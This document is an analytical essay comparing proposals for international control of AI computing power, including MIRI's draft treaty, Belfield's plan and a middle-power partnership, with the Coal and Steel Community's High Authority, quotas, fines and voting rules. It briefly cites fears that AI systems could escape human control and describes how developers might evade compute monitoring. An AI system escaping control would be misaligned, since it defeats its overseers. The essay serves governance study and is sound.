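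The main objection is that the Allies would have given up control of the Ruhr in any case. By 1949 the United States clearly intended to create a West German state largely free of outside supervision, and Monnet's own group had expected France to give way. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* even calls the Community a bargain between West Germany and the United States rather than between West Germany and France. If the objection is right, the treaty did not free the Ruhr, but it did change how France gave up control. The French government proposed the exchange itself and got access to German coal and a say over German industry in return. French voters and ministers probably found that easier to accept than a series of defeats in negotiations with Washington. This claim concerns the years from 1950 to 1952 and does not depend on whether the High Authority ever set prices.

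## Proposals for international control of AI computing power, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international bodies to control compute, the processing capacity used for AI. Some fear an arms race between the United States and China, and others fear that future AI systems will escape human control. Schuman wanted neither France nor Germany to control coal and steel alone, and some of these researchers likewise want no country to control compute alone.

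### Why compute

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's billions of numerical settings. They measure this work in simple calculations called floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield thinks another jump of that size is possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of chips, hundreds of billions of dollars and as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

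Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which developers also need but which anyone can copy cheaply and in secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical controls, explains that large training sites use enough power to be noticeable, that governments can deny chips to particular buyers, and that regulators can count the computing operations used in training.

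Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them need not affect phones or cars. They also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile them for long.

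Regulators would prefer to judge models by their capabilities, but these are often unknown until after training, so some governments have used training compute as a rough guide to risk. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Who holds the chips

The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to estimates in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. The paper also gives totals for October 2025 in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that then cost about $30,000. The United States had 1,079,000, China 231,000 and the other six G7 members together 79,000. These totals come from a database of chip clusters, so they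 probably miss some that their owners have not disclosed.

Coal and steel were more evenly divided in the 1950s, when West German firms, the largest contributors, paid less than half of the High Authority's first levy.

The gap in compute is unlikely to close soon. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. The total would be several times what the G7 countries other than the United States held in October 2025, but most of the chips would still come from American companies.

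The United States depends on its allies for chip manufacturing, much as French steelworks depended on Ruhr coke. Since October 2022 it has used its position in the supply chain to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Ansari cites one assessment that China's chipmaking is generations behind in key areas and another that its recent chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

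### Pooling and rationing

Partners who pool compute combine their chips or money to do something none could do alone. The main risk is that a member contributes too little or leaves. Rivals who ration compute agree that each will use less than it could, so each has an incentive to exceed its limit in secret. A rationing agreement therefore needs inspectors who can find hidden chips, while a pool mostly needs to check its members' contributions.

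The Coal and Steel Community used both approaches, through its common market and its production quotas. Most AI proposals rely mainly on one.

### A US–China agreement to limit training

The strictest rationing plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* describes the treaty as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

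An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run the chip register, monitor training and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Its director-general could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The main limits are:

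| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same exceptions |
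| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a declared site open to inspection |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval |

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so nobody could quickly train a banned model on a small undeclared cluster. The ban would cover models like DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model that took about three times the maximum compute to train. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the maximum by mid-2025. Countries would have 120 days to list their larger clusters and move them to declared sites, and would then update the list at least every 90 days.

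Each country would have to enforce the limits on its own companies, although the technical body could order a training run to pause. Members would deny chips to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, perhaps like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

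The draft also bans some AI research. Scher and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor clusters of about five H100s after one year, and less than a single H100 after three, to provide the same safeguard. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think chip limits would fail without the ban.

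The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that governments could misuse the monitoring. It argues that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. This will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. The paper also admits that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign, and suggests starting with transparency measures.

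Other rationing plans are less sweeping. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. Power use is easier to check than training, but companies could still gain compute by installing more efficient chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global "pause button". According to Ansari, this would include a chip registry and tamper-proof caps that stop a chip once it reaches a set number of operations.

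### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's plan, posted online in July 2025, combines rationing for outsiders with pooling among allies. It consists of four institutions, which countries would join mainly to get advanced chips.

Under proposed national regulation, companies planning the largest training runs, currently those above about 10²⁶ FLOP, would notify their government in advance and might eventually need its approval. Auditors would check large data centres, and independent testers would examine models before release. A company that refused to comply could lose the right to build up large stocks of advanced chips.

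An International AI Agency would set common safety standards and check whether countries met them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. It would also help members share AI's benefits. Belfield expects the agency to begin with remote monitoring and add inspections later, because the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model rules for inspections.

Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by meeting the standards. The agency would have no power to penalise companies, but its findings would determine whether a country could import them in bulk from members. Belfield concedes that this could encourage smuggling and seem unfair to countries without chip industries. He thinks China would probably stay outside the agency at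 first, but argues that the agreement, unlike current export controls, would at least offer it a way to regain access.

Belfield's final proposal is for the United States, its allies and leading companies to build very large computing clusters and train the most advanced models together. He bases it on the F-35 fighter programme, whose partners gained access to technology and contracts according to what they paid. The programme also ran far over budget.

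Belfield rates this joint project between the United States and its allies as more legitimate and safer than a private project or an American government one, but as the least feasible of the three. The United States might prefer to work alone, but it needs its allies' chips, energy and researchers. The allies could threaten to build a rival project, though Belfield doubts that Asian allies who rely on American protection would do so. He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has military uses and the risk of espionage is too high.

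### A partnership of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with skilled researchers and some compute but too little money to keep up alone. According to the proposal, these countries otherwise have to either buy foreign AI, whose owners could cut them off, or adopt less AI and fall behind.

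The case for pooling is based on cost. A developer pays roughly the same to train a model whether a million people use it or a hundred million. The paper projects that in 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Ten countries splitting the cost of the training run equally would pay $660 million each.

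The partnership would run a few central facilities under appointed managers. Governments would supervise the managers but not direct them day to day. Members could contribute money, chips, data or researchers and receive rights to use the models in return. They could link their data centres for some of the work, but the partnership would have no authority over chips that members kept for themselves.

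The plan names CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Its claim that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China is optimistic, because the count includes people who left those countries long ago and may not want to return. The partnership would also still depend on American chips, whose sale Washington could block. The plan argues that the partnership would be useful even if it never matched the leaders, because members would have better models and more influence over international rules.

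Others have proposed a "CERN for AI" with a wider membership. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes it as a civilian project in which many countries and companies pool their resources. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, suggests that such a project might bring rivals together, since each could withhold investment if it had safety concerns. But it also warns that an oppressive government could capture a central project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* cautiously favours an international project over a global one led by the United Nations. The international project would be easier to set up and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian states, but it would be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict.

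### What inspectors could check now

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor compute, verify claims about it or enforce limits. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and cloud companies can report how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Electricity records can help reveal large sites, as they did in the 1980s when the Commission's steel inspectors used power bills to look for unrecorded output.

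None of these methods is enough by itself. AI training cannot be distinguished from other computing, such as a climate simulation, by power use alone. Software that analyses power, network traffic and chip activity together has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

Locating chips may soon become easier. A trusted server could send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby. Researchers estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

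The tools a treaty would need most are further from being ready. These include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that shut down a chip that lacks a valid licence. By one estimate, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to install them widely enough. By the end of those five and a half to eight years, more countries may be able to make advanced chips.

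MIRI's draft treaty would not depend on these tools at first, because inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. It would depend more on finding every large cluster. Countries would search for hidden chips using sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

Developers could also evade limits by splitting up their work. Ansari cites a calculation that a company could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an older language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, each of those jobs would have escaped monitoring. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on several continents connected by the ordinary internet. It is unclear whether the largest models could be trained this way, but if they could, a large data centre would be a less reliable sign of a large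 training run.

A government could alter its own chips as well. Ansari thinks a treaty should require only that chips show evidence of tampering, not that they be impossible to alter. Even a powerful state would struggle to modify thousands of chips one by one without inspectors noticing. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be harder to find, because it could affect a whole production run.

Many countries may object to controls like these even if they work, because states that could remotely switch off the chips they make would have power over every country that imported them. Ansari notes that researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

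### Diplomacy up to October 2026

Governments have cooperated mainly on testing AI and sharing information. Ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. China was not among them, but it took part in the wider summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, governments promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but they set no limits on compute.

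National rules have also proved easy to reverse. A US executive order issued in October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, and the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading American technology companies. Neither caps training or data centre construction. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits, but the government cannot legally enforce those promises. The dialogue could eventually lead to talks about limits, but MIRI's proposal would also require each government to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

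### The missing coal and steel precedent

Compute proposals rarely mention the Schuman Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the models that scholars have used for international AI institutions, such as the civil aviation organisation, the United Nations climate panel, CERN and arms control treaties. It does not list the Coal and Steel Community among them. The "pause button" paper draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes, an export control arrangement and the American programme that speeded up Covid-19 vaccines.

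At least one proposal published online uses the coal and steel model. It would place most of the compute for advanced AI under an international organisation, which would at first take decisions through a streamlined procedure modelled on the Community's. Joint control is meant to remove a country's fear of falling permanently behind a rival, which might otherwise convince it that its safest option was to cripple the rival's AI projects, even at the risk of nuclear war. Schuman's reasoning about coal and steel was similar, although the Community's members were already allies or about to become allies when they accepted binding decisions.

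## Would a body setting compute quotas gain the High Authority's leverage?

A new agency could copy all the High Authority's powers and still be much weaker, because those powers depended on the institutions and politics around them. The High Authority gave orders directly to firms, and national officials enforced its fines. It had inspectors, its own tax and a court that could confirm its decisions. The United States supported it, and West Germany was keen to join because the treaty gave it the same standing as France. The comparisons with compute below are mostly inferences from the treaty and from recent figures on chips.

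### Orders, fines and inspectors

A compute agency would have far fewer firms to deal with than the High Authority did. The Ruhr's coal sales organisation alone had 55 member companies in 1955. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip supply is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of total compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

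However, the High Authority supervised producers, while the main worry about AI is what people do with the chips. The treaty did not cover factories that only bought steel. An agency built the same way would know how many chips Nvidia had sold but not which of them were training a banned model. To control how chips are used, it would also have to give orders to data centre owners and AI developers, which are often separate companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so an agency that watched only them would miss most of the chips.

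Under Article 63, the High Authority could put conditions into steelworks' sales contracts, which let it reach users through their suppliers. A compute agency could likewise have chipmakers and cloud companies write a training limit into their contracts. It would then need to give orders to perhaps a dozen suppliers, and a developer that broke the limit would lose its supply of chips.

The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, deals with governments and cannot fine companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the IAEA's past trouble with enforcement among the common objections to an "IAEA for AI". An AI agency that could fine companies directly would avoid part of this problem, but it would need national officials to collect the fines, as the High Authority did. The five largest chip owners are all American, so the agency would depend mainly on the US government.

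If the United States refused to collect a fine, the agency would have to act against the American government, and the High Authority had only weak penalties against governments. The other members of a compute agreement might be able to apply more pressure, because the Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines and Taiwan makes the chips. But both rely on American goodwill, so they would probably hesitate to use this leverage. In China, the agency would need the government to punish companies that the government wants to succeed.

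Inspectors with the rights of national tax officers, like the High Authority's, could examine one useful set of records, the billing data in which cloud companies already track chip-hours, chip types and power use. However, Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Tax officers' rights may also differ much more between China and the United States than they did among the Community's six member states.

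Inspectors of AI compute would also see more sensitive information than the High Authority's inspectors did. The Paris treaty let firms sue over leaks, and money could compensate a steelmaker whose competitor learned its costs, but it could hardly compensate a government whose rival had obtained the design of a military AI system. Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of their own draft treaty.

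### Money, judges and a sponsor

A levy would give a compute agency plenty of money. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour, using all of them for a year would be worth about $350 billion. A levy of 1 per cent, the most the High Authority could charge without the Council's approval, would raise about $3.5 billion. The High Authority collected $43 million in its first thirteen months. The agency could pay for inspectors and laboratories without asking governments for contributions they might withhold.

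American companies would pay roughly 70 per cent of this levy. German firms complained when they paid 47 per cent of the High Authority's levy. American legislators would also have to agree to let an international body tax some of the country's most valuable companies, and there is no sign that they would.

The Court both restrained and strengthened the High Authority. Firms could appeal there, so national officials had no reason to reconsider a fine before enforcing it. In the Belgian coal case, the judges accepted a price-setting power that the treaty did not spell out. EU countries still share the Court's successor, and a European compute pool could use it from the start. The United States and China would probably refuse to let foreign judges overrule them on a technology with military uses. Developers would then challenge the agency's orders in their own national courts, and American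 and Chinese judges might interpret the same limit differently.

In the early 1950s, the American government was stronger than any member of the Community and wanted the scheme to succeed, but it owned none of the mines. It could press Adenauer to accept the treaty's anti-cartel rules, and it lent the High Authority $100 million. No country is in a position to sponsor a compute agency in the same way. The United States could press other governments to join, but it would have the most to give up, and no outside power could put similar pressure on Washington.

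### The 20 per cent rule applied to compute

An ordinary majority in the Council had to include a member that produced at least 20 per cent of the Community's coal and steel, and only France and West Germany did. If the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea adopted the same rule for compute, only the United States would pass the threshold. Abecassis and colleagues put its share at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5, which leaves about 5 for everyone else.

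The United States could therefore block any proposal alone, which neither France nor West Germany could do. It could not impose one, because it would need three other votes. The tie rule could never apply, because it needed the support of two states above the threshold.

For any one member, the other five could divide their votes in 32 ways. The American vote would decide the outcome in 16 of these cases, and the Chinese, British and South Korean votes in six each. Under the 1951 rules, the French and West German votes each decided the outcome in 15 cases, and a small state's vote did so in seven. China would therefore have about as much influence as a small state, despite being the second-largest holder of compute in the world.

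The rule for ending quotas would further favor the United States. It could end a compute quota at any time by proposing to end it and then voting against keeping it, because the other members could not form a valid majority without the United States.

More recent estimates do not change the result. The 75 and 15 per cent shares match Epoch AI's data on large chip clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in autumn 2026, estimates that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will have around 15 per cent by 2031. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain, but even if smuggling had reached the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, China would have had only about 14 per cent of the world's stock by a rough calculation.

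The treaty also counted what a country produced rather than what it owned. On that basis, the largest producer of AI chips would be Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would barely bring China in, and China might drop out again after a year of weak chip supply. It would be simpler to name the United States and China in the treaty and give each a veto, as MIRI's draft does. China's position would then depend on a political decision about its importance, since its share of compute would not justify it. Either government could also block the agency alone, whereas France and West Germany could block the High Authority only together or with the help of smaller states.

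### What a breach would cost

The High Authority could fine a steelworks up to the value of the steel it made above its quota. Under the same rule, an AI developer that exceeded its limit by 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the compute that trained GPT-4, could be fined up to about $1.4 billion. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this estimate assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The excess would then take 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 690 million chip-hours, valued here at $2 each.

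GPU rental prices have risen since autumn 2025. SemiAnalysis, which published *The Great GPU Shortage*, has started an index of one-year H100 contracts, and The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* gives figures from index data. IntuitionLabs collected list prices in October 2026.

| Price per H100-hour | Basis | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $1.2 billion |
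| $2.00 | Assumption used above | $1.4 billion |
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | $1.6 billion |
| $3.99 | Lambda and Runpod list prices, October 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| $5.97 | Amazon prepaid blocks, October 2026 | $4.1 billion |

Large developers rent in bulk for years at a time, so they probably pay closer to the contract prices than the list prices. Newer chips also do more computation per dollar. The $2 assumption therefore looks reasonable for early 2026 and perhaps a little low for the autumn.

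Leading developers could afford any of these fines. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a $1.4 billion fine would equal about 17 days' revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The same fine would add less than 3 per cent to that.

A steelworks that paid the maximum fine lost everything it had earned from the extra steel. A developer would pay for its computing twice but keep the model, and could sell access to it for months or years. If it expected the model to earn more than twice what the computing cost, it might treat the fine as a business expense. Basing the fine on the model's value would solve this in principle, but nobody knows what a new model is worth until customers have used it.

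A developer would at first owe less for refusing to give information than for carrying out a forbidden run. Under the treaty's turnover-based fines, a developer with revenue of $30 billion would owe $300 million for refusing, then about $4 million a day. It could keep inspectors out for almost nine months before it owed as much as the fine for the run. An agency that copied both rules would give developers a reason to hide their records.

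Timing is also a problem. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which together could finish the run in under three weeks. The Commission set steel quotas quarterly and calculated any excess afterwards, which was acceptable because a few thousand extra tonnes of steel did little harm. An agency created because some models were too dangerous to build would have to stop the run before it finished.

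Losing access to new chips would hurt developers more than these fines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025. If rivals kept growing at that rate, a developer that could get no new chips for a year would finish the year with about a quarter of the compute of a rival that started with the same amount. The contract conditions of Article 63 are therefore a better model for a compute agency than the fines in Article 58.

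### Would the industry want quotas?

The steel quotas of the 1980s lasted partly because they supported prices, which most producers wanted. The coal quotas proposed in 1959 were also meant to help producers, by reducing a surplus. A compute quota, by contrast, would restrict companies that want to grow as fast as they can get chips.

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that chip production now limits how fast companies can expand their computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

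The treaty's quota article was written for slumps, so it would not have applied to this market. A chip shortage would have come under Article 59, which shared out scarce supplies without aiming to reduce the total.

A limit on new data centres might still benefit the companies that already own most of the chips, as higher prices benefited steelmakers. Contract prices for H100s rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026 because demand exceeded supply, and a limit would probably raise rental prices further.

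Developers could also save money on training. Suppose three rivals each planned a training run costing the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. If an agency limited them all to half as much computing, each would save roughly $3.3 billion without falling behind the other two. A company that spends heavily only because its competitors do might welcome that. But the limit would have to bind every serious competitor, including new and foreign companies, and investors funded these developers because they expect growth.

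Companies would probably accept a limit on their largest training runs more readily than a limit on chips. They earn their revenue by selling access to existing models, which requires chips. A limit on training runs would let those sales continue, while a limit on chips would reduce them immediately.

The concentration of chip supply partly makes up for this resistance. An agency that could direct TSMC and Nvidia would not need the agreement of every developer. No one ever had that much control over coal, which came from hundreds of pits. Even the single Ruhr company of 1960 would have faced competition from other coalfields and imports. But control over chip supply belongs to Taiwan, the United States and the countries that supply the chipmaking machines. The agency would have it only if they granted it, and they could take it back.

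The leverage might not last either. Coal lost much of its market to oil, over which the High Authority had no power. Better algorithms could similarly weaken compute quotas by reducing the compute needed to train a given model. If algorithms improve at the yearly rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within their proposed training limit about a year after it took effect. Ansari adds that the supply chain is becoming less concentrated.

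### Export controls and the Ruhr Authority

American controls on chip exports to China resemble the Allied controls on the Ruhr in that the countries that imposed them accepted no similar limits on themselves. West Germany at least had a minority vote in the Ruhr Authority, while China has no vote on American export rules.

But the Ruhr Authority made West Germany share its coal with its neighbours, while export controls let the countries that have the chips withhold them from a customer. China depends on foreign chips as French steelworks depended on German coke, but as a target of controls it is closer to West Germany. The best comparison is with the Allied ceiling on German steel, which limited how much of a strategic product a former enemy could make.

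The Allies had an army in the Ruhr to enforce their rules, but the United States has no inspectors in Chinese data centres. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

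The controls have also pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic chips. After official exports of Nvidia chips paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Washington can also relax the controls whenever it likes. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and a rule issued in January allowed officials to license sales case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Progress, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does about as many calculations a second as an H100, so a million of them would increase the compute China had at the end of 2025 by about half. The institute also asks whether these sales would leave fewer chips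 for American customers. German industry complained of a similar problem in 1951, when it was short of coal but had to export some.

An equal regime would put the same training limit and the same inspections on the United States and China, and in return the United States would end export controls on members that complied. China would gain what West Germany gained in 1951, an end to special restrictions and a voice in the rules. Belfield's chip agreement would only partly achieve this equality. China would lose its chip imports if it broke the safety standards, but the United States would keep the chips it already had, and might still be able to buy more, if it did the same.

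Sharing out chips during a shortage would be harder than agreeing on a training limit. Under the Paris treaty's formula, based on consumption and exports, the United States would get roughly 72 per cent of new chips and China 10, which would preserve the gap between them. A formula that gave China a larger share would take chips from American companies that already cannot get enough.

A training limit would apply equally to both countries, but the United States would give up more because it has the lead. France also gave up an advantage in 1950, but Monnet's group expected France to lose its hold on the Ruhr anyway. The United States has less reason to expect to lose its lead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. To accept a limit, the American government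 would have to fear the race itself more than losing its lead.

The six were also allies or about to become allies. France would have lost its guaranteed access to German coke if the Community had collapsed. China, by contrast, would keep the chips it had imported under a compute agreement even if the agreement collapsed, and could use them for military purposes until they went out of date. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor funded jointly by the United States, China, Russia and four other members. ITER shows that rivals can share an expensive project, but its members did not have to limit their own fusion research, and a compute agreement would require that kind of restraint.

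A regime that treated the United States and China equally could probably replace export controls only after both countries had decided they wanted a limit on compute. It could then make the limit easier for China to accept.

### Checks on a powerful agency

An agency that could stop any large training run could also decide who was allowed to build advanced AI. It might favour some companies, or its most powerful member might use its inspectors to spy on other members. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty carries some risk of this kind.

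The most useful safeguard in the Paris treaty may be that it left the ownership of mines and steelworks unchanged. The High Authority could limit a firm's production, but it had no steel of its own to sell or withhold. A compute agency should likewise own no large clusters and train no models. Anyone who captured it could then obstruct other developers but would not gain a powerful AI system. A joint project that trained the most advanced models would be more dangerous if captured, although *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that keeping development in one institution might make it easier to secure.

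The limits on the High Authority's powers would also work well in a compute treaty, though it would need more flexibility because algorithms and chips change quickly. The Paris treaty's procedure for limited amendments required the agreement of the High Authority and five of the six governments, the Court's approval and three-quarters of the votes cast in the Assembly. That procedure would suit a major change, such as regulating a new type of chip, but would be too slow for adjusting a training limit every year.

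Firms could claim damages if the High Authority harmed them through its own fault. If a compute agency wrongly made a developer stop work on 100,000 H100s for 30 days, the idle chips would cost about $144 million at $2 per chip per hour. The levy could easily cover damages of that size, and the prospect of paying them might make officials more careful. The agency would still need judges whom both sides trusted and who were allowed to see secret evidence.

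The Assembly's power to dismiss the High Authority would be much harder to copy, because it relied on members from elected parliaments that included opposition parties. Delegates from China's legislature would be unlikely to vote against their government, and delegates from other countries might respond by voting as a bloc. The rule that officials take no instructions from governments would also be hard to copy, because the High Authority's members could ignore their home governments without risking their freedom, and a Chinese official might not be able to.

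A looser arrangement might reduce the danger without an assembly. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compares a single institution with several overlapping ones, and some of the researchers it cites prefer global standards and existing international law. One body could inspect data centres while another decided on penalties and exporters controlled the chips. This would make the whole system harder to misuse but easier to stall, because a violation would lead to a penalty only if each body did its part. The High Authority, which answered to the Court, could itself inspect a firm, find a violation and impose a fine.

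An agency could still enforce a limit under most of these checks. Firms could appeal the Commission's steel quotas, but the Commission enforced them for almost eight years, because its decisions stayed in force during a case unless the Court suspended them. The need for the Council's concurrence weakened the High Authority much more. In 1959 it could fine any mine in the Community, but it could not set production quotas without that concurrence.

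Writing the training limit into a compute treaty could reduce this weakness. The agency could then enforce the limit without proving that a crisis existed or asking ministers for permission. Governments would approve the limit once, when they ratified the treaty, and could change it later by a fixed procedure.

The United States and China would probably still insist on a veto over individual decisions, and MIRI's draft gives them one. An agency subject to that veto could catch a company that broke the limit against its government's wishes, but could do little about one that had its government's help.
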